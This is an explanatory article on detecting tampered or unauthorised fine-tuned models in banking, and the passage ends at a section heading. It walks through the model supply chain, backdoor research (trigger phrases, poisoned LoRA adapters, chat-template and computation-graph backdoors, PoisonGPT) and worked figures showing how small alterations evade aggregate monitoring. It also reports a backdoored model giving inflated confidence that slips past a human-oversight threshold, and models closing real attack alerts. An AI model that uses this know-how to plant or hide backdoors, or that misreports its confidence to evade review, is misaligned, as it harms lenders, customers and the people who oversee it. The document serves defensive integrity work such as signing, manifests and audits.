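# Detecting tampered and unauthorised fine-tuned models with integrity checks and AI bills of materials

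## What a fine-tuned model consists of and how it can be altered

A fine-tuned model is an existing machine-learning model, called the base model, that someone has trained further for a particular task. Banks, insurers and compliance teams use fine-tuned models to read documents, flag transactions and draft decisions, because adapting a published model costs far less than training one from scratch. Before the model goes live, the organisation validates and authorises one exact combination of model, settings and software, called the approved version. Months later, the model in use may be different. An engineer may have loaded a newer file, a hosting company may have switched to a cheaper variant, or an intruder may have edited the weights, which are the learned numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Integrity checks are methods for detecting such changes.

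A tampered model is one that someone altered to make it behave differently from the approved version. An unauthorised model is any model used without approval, whether or not anyone meant harm.

For example, a lender wants a credit assistant that reads a loan application with its payslips and bank statements, writes a short summary, and recommends approving the application, declining it or referring it to a human underwriter. The lender starts from an open-weight base model, one whose developer has published the weights. It pays a contractor to adapt the model using past applications and rents servers from a hosting company to run the result.

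### The parts of a deployed model

What the lender's staff call "the model" is at least seven things, and a change to any of them can change a recommendation.

| Part | What it is | Its role in the credit assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | The numbers from the developer's original training, usually billions of them | General ability to read and write |
| Adapter (LoRA) | A small file of low-rank weight changes that the software applies on top of an unchanged base | What the contractor's training added about the lender's credit decisions |
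| Tokenizer | The rules that cut text into tokens, the numbered fragments a model processes | Turns "£41,500 a year" into a handful of numbers |
| Configuration | Settings for layer sizes, numerical precision, text formatting and the randomness of the output | Fixes, among other things, whether the same application gets the same answer twice |
| Computation graph | The sequence of arithmetic operations in which the weights take part | The route from application to recommendation |
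| System prompt | Standing instructions that precede every request | "Refer any applicant whose debts exceed 40% of income" |
| Serving software | The programs that load the files, queue requests and return answers | Connects the model to the loan-processing system |

A model's weights sit in blocks, each a rectangular table of numbers. If W₀ is one block of the base model and W\* is the same block after fine-tuning, the difference Δ = W\* − W₀ is the drift from the base. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves W₀ unchanged and trains an adapter made of two thin tables, B and A, whose product is the entire change, so W\* = W₀ + BA (up to a fixed scaling factor). A block with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, and together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. Adapters therefore take little compute to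 train and are easy to share. A small adapter can still do harm. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a malicious adapter can change behaviour while the base weights stay exactly as published.

Changing parts other than the weights can also alter a model's behaviour, though people tend to treat some of these parts as packaging. One example is the chat template, a small program, usually distributed with the model, that runs on every request and arranges the system prompt and the user's text into the format used in training. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) modified the templates of eighteen models but left the weights untouched, so an inspection of the weights alone would have passed all eighteen. Factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average when a chosen phrase appeared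 in the input, and they measured no degradation without it.

An attacker can also tamper with the tokenizer or the computation graph. A modified tokenizer can split a sensitive string differently, so that the model receives something other than what a reader sees. An altered graph can contain extra operations that take effect only for certain inputs. Google calls this an architectural backdoor in an April 2025 post launching a software library for signing models.

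### From download to API

Google's post describes three stages in building such an application: training the base model, fine-tuning it, and embedding it in a product. Different teams, sometimes in different companies, usually handle these stages, and someone could alter the model at each handover. The credit assistant involves more handovers than those between these three stages. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), which is joint government guidance, lists data, models, software, infrastructure and third-party services as separate things an organisation has to source or manage.

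The lender's engineers begin by downloading the base model from Hugging Face, the largest public hub for open-weight models. Each model there is a repository of weights, configuration and sometimes code, identified by the author's name followed by the model's name. Whoever controls the author's account can change the repository's contents while keeping the same name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that a stranger can sometimes do this too, because Hugging Face releases an author's name when the account is deleted and lets anyone register it again. They registered abandoned names that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still listed in their catalogues, uploaded their own models, and got their code to run on the machines that deployed them.

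A company takeover makes this harder to notice. After a transfer of ownership, Hugging Face redirects the old name to the new one, so the lender's download script keeps working. If someone then re-registers the old name, the redirect breaks and the script fetches that person's model without interruption. Google now scans its catalogue daily for orphaned models, but this doesn't protect a script that fetches a model by name alone.

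Next, the contractor chooses the training examples and procedure, trains the adapter, and hands over a file of numbers that nobody can judge by reading. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, points out that anyone can verify the published base weights, but nobody can independently verify the adapter's training data, procedure or authorship. Taking a ready-made adapter from a hub instead of hiring a contractor does not help much because, as *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, users can download adapters and use them immediately, without any institutional review.

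An engineer then merges the adapter into the base, adding each product BA to its block W₀ and saving the sums as new files. Merging simplifies serving, but the merged files match neither the published base nor the contractor's adapter, so comparing them directly with either will fail even when nothing is wrong. Someone with access to the merging script, or to the automated build pipeline that runs it, can merge a different adapter and produce equally plausible files. The lender could instead keep the adapter separate and have the server apply it at start-up. The base could then still be checked against the published files, but an intruder would need to swap only one small file.

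The next step, quantisation, stores each weight with fewer bits, say 4 instead of 16, to save memory. This is a legitimate change that rewrites nearly every number in the model. Base-model developers typically publish full-precision weights and leave quantisation to others. Fogel and colleagues report that, as of April 2026, Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million files in GGUF, a common single-file format for quantised models, across roughly 180,000 repositories. A lender that downloads one of these files trusts the volunteer who packaged it as well as the original developer. If the lender instead quantises the model itself after validating the assistant, it has not tested the version it is about to deploy.

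The finished files go into a registry, the lender's internal store of model versions, where a label such as "production" points to one version. Registry administrators can replace a file or move the label, as can anyone who obtains their credentials or controls the pipeline that publishes to the registry. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?* lists leaked secrets, over-permissioned integrations and weak access controls among the risks surrounding models. An attacker can exploit these without any knowledge of machine learning.

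The hosting company copies the files to its servers. Its staff, or an intruder with their access, can alter the files, the settings or the serving software. The lender's own developers also affect this stage through the code they put around the model. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) studies the kind of wrapper code and metadata that developers copy from example repositories and demo applications. It argues that this outer layer can influence what the user sees even when the serving engine is trusted.

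The path ends at the API, the network interface to which the loan-processing system sends each application. The lender sees some text and a model name. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) represents the advertised service as C = (m, v, q, φ, E), where m is the model family, v the version, q the numerical precision, φ the settings for generating text and serving requests, and E the conventions of the API itself. The model name is only the provider's claim about all of these. An honest provider may run the right weights on software that produces slightly different answers. Another may lower the precision without making that clear, or serve a different model and return the requested name. The most adversarial case in *Ventor-QTest* is a provider that recognises audit queries and sends only those to the genuine model.

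Organisations can avoid relying on an outside provider by owning their servers, but this is expensive for large models. According to the official guide cited by Wu and colleagues, the smallest deployment of Kimi K2, an open-weight model, for long inputs uses 16 specialised processors. Many organisations therefore rent. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that several providers offer nominally the same model on different infrastructure.

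### Malicious, well-meant and accidental changes

People with the same access may alter a model for different reasons. Security researchers study malicious changes most, and these usually take the form of a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The contractor might train the credit assistant to recommend approval whenever an application contains a certain odd phrase. Lelle tested a similar backdoor on a small model that screens text for attempts to manipulate other AI systems, adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones. When the trigger phrase was placed in front of them, all 60 attacks in the test set got through. Accuracy on ordinary inputs was 95.7%, the same as for the adapter trained without poisoned examples, so ordinary test scores gave no warning. This is a single-author preprint on small models,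 and a credit assistant might be harder or easier to corrupt.

Other changes come from employees who think they are helping. In February 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, briefly refused to use sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had edited the system prompt without asking anyone for confirmation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Users spotted the new instruction because xAI let them view its system prompts. A lender's prompt is normally private, so no outside reader would catch a similar edit, such as an underwriter's manager relaxing the debt limit.

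Requiring code review for prompt changes did not prevent a repeat. In May 2025 Grok began to bring up theories about "white genocide" in South Africa, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that someone had circumvented that review. Neither episode required access to the weights.

A model's behaviour can also change by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that degraded the answers of its Claude models in August and September of that year, though nobody had decided to change the models. The first bug sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers with the wrong configuration. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first, but a routine change to how traffic was balanced raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. The second was a misconfiguration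 on another group of servers that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions. The company's own evaluations missed the degradation that users were reporting, in part because the models often recover well from isolated mistakes.

Authorised changes can also make a model perform worse. In April 2026 Anthropic added a system-prompt instruction to make its models less wordy, found that in combination with other prompt changes it hurt the quality of their programming, and withdrew it four days later. For a lender, this means that even an authorised prompt edit creates a new version, which earlier validation results do not cover.

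### Four questions about one model

A hash is a short value computed from a file, which in practice changes whenever any bit of the file changes. A signature is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a given key vouched for a given hash. An AI bill of materials (AI-BOM, also called an SBOM for AI) is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets, software and services that make up an AI system. For the credit assistant, it would include the base model, the adapter and the serving software, among many other components. A black-box check uses only a model's answers to queries, without access to its weights.

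With tools like these the lender can ask four questions, and it is easy to take the answer to one for the answer to another:

1. Is this the approved file?
2. Does it descend from the claimed base?
3. Does it behave as it did at validation?
4. Is it the model now answering?

A matching hash means that the file in the registry is bit-for-bit identical to the one the lender approved. If the contractor inserted the backdoor before approval, the hash will still match. A mismatch doesn't prove tampering, because a harmless second quantisation of the same model also produces a different hash.

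The lender paid for a light adaptation of a named base model, and it may want to check that the merged model contains no other changes. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, treat the fine-tuner as untrusted and construct cryptographic proofs that a model differs from its base only within agreed limits, such as a change of rank 8 or less. They state that such a proof covers the structure of the change and does not guarantee benign behaviour, so a model altered by a poisoned rank-8 adapter could still pass.

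To learn how the assistant behaves, the lender has to run it on test applications and compare the results with those from validation. This can catch harmful changes that no file check would detect, such as an edit to the system prompt. But the tests only cover the inputs somebody thought to include, so Lelle's poisoned adapter would have passed a test set that lacked the trigger. Good scores also don't show that the model is the one that was validated, since a different model may score just as well.

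The lender cannot tell which model is answering from the files in its registry, because the model runs on someone else's machine. The registry may hold the right version while the server runs last month's, or while one server in fifty has the wrong settings. The lender can, however, compare the API's answers with those of a trusted copy. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the service is not behaving like that copy under the stated settings. Wu and colleagues caution that text alone cannot prove which component changed or whether anyone intended the change.

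## How a small alteration changes a lending, fraud or compliance decision

The simplest way to monitor a bank's model is to track aggregate figures, such as its approval rate for applications, its escalation rate for alerts, or its accuracy on a fixed test set. Some alterations barely move these figures but still change decisions worth millions. A backdoor can reverse decisions in cases the attacker chooses. A broader change can shift the approval threshold for everyone or for one group of customers. An altered model that sorts alerts can keep a suspicious case from reaching investigators.

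### Reversing chosen cases

Suppose the contractor has given the credit assistant a backdoor that recommends approval for any application containing a certain phrase, and sells the phrase to 50 people a month whom the lender would otherwise refuse. If the lender receives 100,000 applications a month and normally approves 60%, the 50 extra approvals raise its approval rate to 60.05%.

Chance alone typically moves the monthly approval rate by more than the contractor's 50 extra approvals do. If each of 100,000 applications independently has a 60% chance of approval, the standard deviation of the monthly rate (the usual measure of chance variation) is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100,000), or about 0.155 percentage points, which is 155 applications. Real months vary more than this, because advertising, interest rates and seasons affect who applies. Yet at $20,000 a loan, the lender lends $1 million a month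 to people it meant to refuse.

The excess approvals become easier to detect over time, but slowly. Reversed refusals grow in proportion to time and chance fluctuations only in proportion to its square root, so the excess takes about 38 months to reach two standard deviations, a common threshold for suspicion. By then the lender has lent $38 million to the contractor's customers, and the calculation assumes that the true approval rate stayed at exactly 60% throughout. Defaults are also hard to distinguish from chance. If 3% of borrowers normally default, a month's lending leads to about 1,800 defaults, with a standard deviation of about 42. Even if all 50 of the contractor's customers default, that is only 1.2 standard deviations. The test set does not reveal the alteration either, because none of its applications contains the phrase.

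Researchers have built backdoors of this kind into models that make decisions. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Risks of Jev*, studied Jev, a commercial model that answers a question about a case by choosing among fixed answers and giving them probabilities. In their fraud-review example, a new account starts several large transfers to recipients it has never paid before, and the bank uses the model to decide whether to send the transaction for review. The normal answer is yes, with probability 0.87. When a trigger word is placed before the same text, a backdoored model answers no, with probability 0.94.

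Wang and colleagues tested customer-service tasks, not this fraud case. They used NanoJev, a small open-source counterpart whose training they could control, and gave it three tasks: choosing a support team for a request, recognising a request to cancel a subscription, and rating the severity of a fault. They added 50 or 100 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean training examples to teach the model to send requests containing the trigger to the billing team. They also added triggered examples from the other two tasks with correct answers, so that the trigger would affect only the choice of team. The backdoored models sent between 76.1% and 100% of triggered requests to billing, depending on the trigger, the amount of poisoned data and the training method. Before this training, the model sent 2% of them to billing.

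The backdoored model's accuracy on requests without the trigger was between 90.4% and 94.0%, compared with 84.0% for the original model. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the extra training on these tasks rather than to the backdoor. But a buyer who compared the two models on a test set would have chosen the backdoored one. The percentages may not apply to a bank, because NanoJev is tiny by current standards, the test set contained only 75 routing requests, and picking a support team is much simpler than judging a loan.

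Many credit and fraud models read tables of numbers, not text. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) poisoned four such models, using datasets that included 284,807 public card transactions. With 1% of the training data poisoned, every model labelled more than 99.7% of transactions containing the trigger as fraud, while accuracy on untouched transactions stayed above 99.9%. Someone could use such a backdoor to get a rival merchant's payments blocked. A thief would want the reverse, for fraud to pass as legitimate, but it is harder to tell how well the attack does this because 99.8% of the transactions are legitimate to begin with. The high accuracy is not reassuring either, because a model that never flagged fraud would be right 99.8% of the time.

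Loan files are long, and length seems to weaken a trigger. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBackdoor*, had an AI agent write poisoned training data automatically and tested the results on several tasks. The one closest to underwriting was the review of scientific papers, in which a model reads a long document and recommends accepting or rejecting it. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter model on genuine conference reviews, then trained it again on data in which some papers contained a stock sentence and received a "strong accept" regardless of quality. They then put the sentence into 100 test papers:

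| Share of poisoned examples in the second training | Test papers given a "strong accept" |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8% |
| 30% | 21% |
| 40% | 32% |
| 50% | 56% |

In a shorter task that involved recommending a particular brand, 100 poisoned examples alongside 1,000 clean ones were enough to achieve success rates of 82% to 93% on three smaller models. Li and colleagues suggest that the length of the papers diluted the trigger.

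If the credit assistant behaved like the 8% model, the contractor would need about 625 triggered applications to obtain his 50 approvals. The lender would then hold 575 unsuccessful applications containing the same odd sentence, which a fraud analyst might well notice. At a 56% success rate, the contractor would need only about 90 applications. Another round of training on clean reviews cut the paper-review backdoor's success rate to zero, but the brand-recommendation backdoor still worked 73% of the time after similar retraining. So a lender that retrains its assistant on clean data might remove a backdoor without knowing about it, but it can't count on this.

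The trigger can also be the emotional style of a message, such as hostile and urgent. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote about 1% of the training examples in the chosen style and report success rates above 98.25% on their main test models, each with about 7 billion parameters. The tasks were general instructions and text classification, not finance. If an insurer's claims model had a trigger like this, investigators would have no shared word to search for in the reversed cases, and honest customers could set it off by writing angrily.

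### Moving the line between approval and refusal

Other alterations affect many people slightly. A changed adapter might make the credit assistant treat the 40% debt-to-income limit in its system prompt as 42%, or apply the limit more strictly to one group. The table compares how several alterations affect the lender's overall approval rate in one month.

| Alteration | Decisions changed | Overall approval rate | Standard deviations from 60% |
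|---|---|---|---|
| A trigger reverses chosen refusals | 50 | 60.05% | 0.3 |
| The approval rate falls by 2 points for a group of 5,000 | 100 | 59.90% | 0.6 |
| The limit becomes slightly looser for everyone | 300 | 60.30% | 1.9 |
| The limit becomes clearly looser for everyone | 1,000 | 61.00% | 6.5 |

Monitoring total approvals works best for detecting a general shift. A rise of one percentage point in the approval rate would stand out immediately, although staff might attribute it to stronger applicants. A rise of 0.3 points would add $6 million of lending in the first month and could look like chance, but it would reach 2.7 standard deviations after the second month.

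A fall in the approval rate for one group is harder to see. Among 5,000 applicants, a drop from 60% to 58% means 100 fewer approvals. The standard deviation from chance for a group this size is about 0.69 points, so the drop is about 2.9 standard deviations, enough to worry anyone who checked that group separately. But it lowers the overall rate among the lender's 100,000 applicants by only a tenth of a point. Checking each group separately also produces false alarms. If the lender checked twenty groups of 5,000 every month, chance alone would produce about one deviation of this size a year.

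The lender also needs the approved version's figures for each group, because a model can treat groups differently without having been tampered with. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) reports simulated credit decisions in which language models approved minority applicants less often on average or offered them worse terms. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), however, reports that Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight Google model, approved applications with typically Black and typically white names at the same rate. A gap that was absent at validation is more suspicious than one that was already there, though a change in who applies could also produce it.

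In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) tried to turn credit models against a group, using a German credit dataset with gender as the protected characteristic. They added as many poisoned records as there were genuine ones and trained several standard models on the mixture. For logistic regression, a common method in credit scoring, the gap between men's and women's rates of favourable outcomes grew by 78 percentage points. They argue that the attack may go unnoticed if nobody monitors fairness for that group, but accuracy also fell by 23.5 points, which any routine test would catch. An older method, run for comparison, widened the gap by 37 points and reduced accuracy by 6.5 points. Both effects are much larger than the 2-point fall in the table. Adding far fewer poisoned records would presumably reduce accuracy much less, but these results don't show how small the loss can get.

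An attacker could also train a model to discriminate only when an input contains a trigger. *Anchoring Bias* (2026) describes such a backdoor for models that process images and text. The attacker trains the model so that its accuracy for a targeted group is close to its accuracy for everyone else on ordinary inputs, but very different on inputs containing the trigger. A lender that compared this model's test results by group would find equal treatment, because its test applications would lack the trigger. Comparing live decisions by group could reveal the difference, but only if enough real applications contained the trigger.

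### Keeping a case from the reviewer

Banks run software that flags unusual transactions, and someone has to sort the alerts. In anti-money-laundering work, according to *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), an analyst must quickly decide whether an alert has an innocent explanation, needs continued monitoring, or should become a case for deeper investigation and possibly a report to the authorities. Fraud teams sort alerts in a similar way, as do sanctions teams, who must decide whether a payee with the same name as someone on a sanctions list is that person. If a model sorts alerts first and closes one, an investigator may never look at it.

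*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) presents a scenario from computer security. A team uses a language model to filter thousands of alerts, about 90% of which it can discard, down to a few hundred. It then switches to a fine-tuned version of the same model that scores better on a security benchmark. Someone has trained that version to dismiss alerts about one user, Alice. The same could easily happen in a bank, where Alice could be a customer who launders money or a company whose payments breach sanctions. As with NanoJev, the better test score was a reason to install the poisoned model.

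Suppose a bank's software raises 10,000 alerts a month and the approved model escalates 500 of them. A tampered version escalates 490, because it closes ten alerts about one customer. The escalation rate falls from 5% to 4.9%, which is less than half a standard deviation. Spot checks help only modestly. If reviewers re-examine a random 2% of closed alerts, they have about an 18% chance of picking at least one of the ten, and they may then take it for an ordinary mistake.

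Language models can make many mistakes even when nobody has altered them. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports that untampered models sorting computer-security alerts closed about 90% of the false alarms, but also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts that showed a real attack. Of the 39 attack cases that earlier software had detected, 12 to 17 were left with no open alert and disappeared from the analysts' queue. Because the number of lost cases varied by five without any tampering, one or two deliberate suppressions would be very hard to identify from the totals.

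A bad loan eventually produces a loss that someone has to explain, but a wrongly closed money-laundering alert costs the bank nothing at first. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (2026) models how a compromise at an AI vendor would spread through the banking system. In its account, if the vendor's model becomes worse at ranking these alerts without anyone noticing, laundering goes undetected for longer and the bank's legal liability grows, so the eventual loss depends on how long the problem lasted.

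### When the model only recommends

A human underwriter decides whether to accept the credit assistant's recommendation. This is realistic, since *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* acknowledges that lenders don't normally let a language model make lending decisions directly. Human review protects the lender only as far as underwriters overrule the wrong recommendations. If they accept 80% of them, the contractor needs 63 triggered applications instead of 50 to get the same $1 million, and if they accept half, he needs 100.

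The lender may not know what percentage of wrong recommendations its underwriters accept. Its records show how often they agree with the assistant overall, but most recommendations are presumably right, so careful and careless underwriters would both have high agreement rates. To measure the percentage, the lender could mix in test files with planted errors and count how many the underwriters miss.

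The assistant also writes the summary of each application, and an underwriter with a long queue may read little else. If the trigger makes the assistant leave out a missed payment as well as recommend approval, the file will look sound and the underwriter will have no reason to object. Backdoors can alter statements of fact as well as recommendations. Li and colleagues trained models to claim, when a trigger appeared, that McDonald's is a famous AI company. With 100 poisoned examples, this worked 95% of the time on a Llama model, 100% on a Mistral model and 44% on a Qwen model.

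Firms can limit what a model may do without a human. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* tests a rule that lets the model close an alert only if it reports a confidence of at least 0.9 and a risk below 0.9. The rule kept open 14 of the 31 attack alerts that one model had wrongly closed and recovered 6 of the 17 attack cases that had disappeared, but it added 4.6 false alarms a day. That benefit is worth the extra false alarms when the model's errors are unintentional. But the rule relies on numbers that the model supplies, and a tampered model can report whatever numbers its training rewarded. In the fraud-review illustration by Wang and colleagues, the backdoored answer has a higher probability than the correct one, 0.94 against 0.87, so a threshold of 0.9 would let the backdoored answer through.

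Some outputs also start further steps automatically. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, describes chains in which a model's output leads to a blocked transaction or a changed risk threshold with little opportunity for human oversight. Outputs can also become training data. If the lender trains its next credit assistant on its own past decisions, the 50 approvals a month become examples of good lending, and the new assistant may learn to approve applications containing the phrase even though nobody has tampered with that assistant.

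### Demonstrations and incidents

In July 2023, the French start-up Mithril Security published PoisonGPT, an early and widely cited demonstration of a tampered language model. Its engineers edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open-weight, general-purpose model, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. They uploaded the result to Hugging Face under a name one letter short of that of the real developer, EleutherAI. On the benchmark they used, its accuracy differed from the original's by 0.1 percentage points. The demonstration did not involve lending or fraud, but it showed that someone could make a narrow change by editing weights directly, without poisoned training data, and that a general test could fail to detect it.

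Neither PoisonGPT nor any of the later work described here documents a tampered model at a financial firm. The results on NanoJev, paper reviews, card transactions and German credit records come from laboratory experiments. Alice is part of an invented scenario, and the spread of a vendor compromise through the banking system was modelled. Zeng and colleagues sort attacks on financial AI into seventeen types, including corrupted training labels that distort trading signals and backdoors that affect credit approval, but they base these types on research into attack methods. They also caution that researchers still test many defences on simplified benchmarks instead of under real financial conditions.

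There are confirmed incidents outside finance, such as the unapproved edits to Grok's system prompt, but anyone could read that chatbot's answers. If tampering turned 50 of a lender's refusals into approvals, each would look ordinary and be visible only to the applicant and a few staff. The number of published cases would therefore be a poor guide to how often such tampering happens.

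## Hashes and signatures on model files

If a lender has recorded the hash of its approved adapter, it can easily detect a tampered one by comparing hashes. This works even if the tampering reverses only 50 decisions in 100,000, which would be hard to find in the lender's approval figures. SHA-256, the usual hash function for this purpose, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. The chance that a given altered file has the same hash as the approved file is one in 2²⁵⁶, or roughly one in 10⁷⁷, and nobody knows a practical way to deliberately create one that does.

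Older hash functions are weaker. In 2017 researchers published two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A contractor who made two adapters with matching hashes could deliver the harmless one for approval and swap in the other later. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* from C2PA, an industry coalition that sets standards for recording where digital files came from, labels one hash in a sample record as SHA-1. The label is probably a mistake, since the same value is labelled SHA-256 elsewhere in the guidance, but a lender's engineers could easily copy it.

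### From file hashes to a signed manifest

The lender first hashes every file in the model's folder and writes the results into a manifest, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes as a list of each file's path and hash. Someone then signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the model later. The checking software confirms that the signature is valid for the manifest, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. If an intruder has altered a file, its hash will no longer match the one in the manifest, and editing the manifest to hide the change would make the signature invalid.

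In April 2025, Google, NVIDIA and the AI security company HiddenLayer released version 1.0 of a free library for signing model files, as part of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) set out the signature format as a standard that other tools can adopt. One signature covers the whole manifest, which can list weights, configuration, tokenizers and datasets. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing does not change the model's files.

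Signing the whole list of files is safer than signing each file. With separate signatures, an intruder could combine this month's base model with last year's adapter, and both signatures would be valid even though nobody had approved the pair.

The signer needs a private key that no one else can use. OMS works with a company's existing certificate system or with plain keys, and *model-signing 1.1.1*, the library's documentation, adds support for hardware devices that hold the key. But someone must guard a long-lived key for years and replace it if it leaks. Google says the average developer would rather not do this, and recommends Sigstore, a set of free signing tools and services, as the default. Signing with Sigstore takes four steps:

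1. An engineer or an automated build process logs in to an identity provider through OpenID Connect, the protocol behind many "log in with Google" buttons.
2. The provider issues a short-lived token. In exchange for it, Sigstore issues a certificate that links the identity to a newly created key and expires after about ten minutes.
3. The library signs the manifest with that key, which nobody needs to keep.
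4. Sigstore adds the signature to a public log that accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to remove old ones.

Whoever checks the model must state which identity and provider they expect, according to *model transparency*, another guide to the library. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models to check for the identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com.

Checking a signature against the right identity matters as much as the cryptography. A stranger who takes over an abandoned author name on Hugging Face, as Saraf and Balassiano did, could sign an altered model with his own account. The signature would be valid, so verification would fail only if the lender expected a different signer. The lender therefore has to learn the developer's identity from somewhere other than the model's page, which the stranger now controls. When Google proposed model signing in 2023, it argued that tampered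 models like PoisonGPT would either fail verification or be traceable to the culprit. However, the signature might be traceable only to a throwaway email account.

The public log helps expose unauthorised signatures. According to PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, the library checks a proof that the signature appears in the log, and signers should watch the log for signatures they didn't make. Google says the log also rules out attacks in which one user receives a different model from everyone else, although somebody would still have to notice that model's separate log entry. A lender that doesn't want competitors to see when it releases a new credit model can run a private Sigstore service, but then outsiders can't watch for suspicious entries.

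Relatively few model suppliers have announced that they sign their models. NVIDIA signs each model version in its NGC catalogue in the OMS format. IBM signs Granite models and has asked the community for feedback on the process. HiddenLayer names Google's Kaggle, a public hub for models and datasets, as another adopter. In 2023 Google wanted hubs to put a badge on every signed model, but its 2025 post still described adding signing to hubs' upload processes as a plan. If a lender's base model comes from a developer that doesn't sign, the lender can only record the hashes itself at the first download and detect later changes.

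### An adapter outside the manifest

Suppose the developer of the lender's base model signs its releases. The lender downloads six files (four of weights, a tokenizer and a configuration file) and verifies them against the developer's manifest. An engineer then puts the contractor's adapter in the same folder. The next verification fails because the manifest was written before the adapter existed and doesn't list it. Sigstore's release notes describe an option to ignore files that are not in the manifest. The engineer turns it on, and the nightly check passes without verifying the adapter.

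Months later an intruder replaces the adapter with a backdoored one. The developer's six files have not changed, so the check passes again, and the lender's records list the model as verified. The result would be the same if the adapter were in a separate folder that the check didn't cover.

To close this gap, the lender writes its own manifest of everything it approved and signs it with its own identity.

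| Component | In the developer's manifest | In the lender's manifest | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four base weight files | Yes | Yes | Match |
| Tokenizer and configuration | Yes | Yes | Match |
| Adapter | No | Yes | **Mismatch** |
| System prompt | No | Yes | Match |
| Serving software | No | Yes | Match |

Verification now fails, and recent versions of the library give details of the cause. The lender also has to turn off the option to ignore unlisted files. Otherwise an intruder could leave the approved adapter unchanged and add a file that the serving software loads at start-up. Some exceptions are reasonable. For example, IBM's instructions skip the folder where the version-control program git keeps its history, which is harmless as long as the serving software never reads that folder.

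Hashing only the weights leaves a similar gap. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) put backdoors into the computation graphs of two language models without changing the weights, so a hash of the weights alone would still have matched. They recommend hashing or signing the full graph. Some formats store the graph and weights in one file, while others, such as the OpenVINO format in C2PA's examples, use two. Hashing every file in full works for both.

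### Signing through merging and quantisation

The lender's complete manifest becomes out of date as soon as an engineer merges the adapter into the base model or quantises the result, because both steps change the weights. Converting a model to another file format also changes the hash, even if it only rearranges the same numbers.

Repeating a legitimate merge can produce a file with a different hash. Suppose a base weight is exactly 1 and the adapter adds 0.003. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, the next value above 1 is about 1.0078, so the sum rounds back to 1 and the adapter's change to that weight is lost. In float16, another 16-bit format, the sum becomes about 1.0029. Two engineers who merge the same adapter into the same base can therefore get different files if they use different number formats, even though neither tampered with anything.

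The old signature can't cover the new files, but the lender can sign each conversion. Before it merges or quantises anything, its build server verifies the input files against their signed manifests. It then runs the conversion, hashes the output and signs a record of the inputs, the tool, its version and settings, and the result. In its 2023 proposal, Google recommended SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification for signed records of how software was built, and argued that training a model is also a kind of build. For the credit assistant, the sequence might be:

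| Step | What to verify first | Who signs the result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the base | – | Developer |
| Train the adapter | Base and training data | Contractor |
| Merge | Base and adapter | Lender's build server |
| Quantise | Merged model | Lender's build server |
| Approve | Quantised model, system prompt and serving software | Lender's validation team |

The validation team signs last, so that its signature covers the quantised files that will actually run.

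C2PA's guidance links versions in a similar way. The record for a fine-tuned model lists the base model and the training dataset as "ingredients", and the record for each saved stage of training can list the stage before it. An adapter that the server applies at start-up is harder to describe. The lender can record it as a fine-tuned model that depends on the base, or record the base and adapter as two models working together. C2PA says it has no guidance yet on combinations of models, so the first option is probably easier for an auditor to interpret.

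Other information about a model can have its own signature. *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a proposal by ralphbean on the signing project's GitHub page, lists the integrity signature, the build record and the bill of materials as separate signed statements in a common format. The bill of materials can repeat the file hashes.

A signed build record is only as reliable as the server that produced it, because an intruder who controls the server can merge a different adapter and sign a false record. A second, separately managed machine can repeat the merge with the same tools and settings. If the hashes match, an intruder would have needed to control both machines to tamper with the result. If they don't, the cause may be tampering or only rounding, and someone has to compare the weights to find out. Repeating a merge takes much less computation than repeating the contractor's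 training, and it can often run on ordinary processors, which makes SLSA easier to apply. Google's 2023 post described existing SLSA build services as a simple solution only for work that doesn't need specialised AI chips.

### The Hugging Face breach and a hub's own checksums

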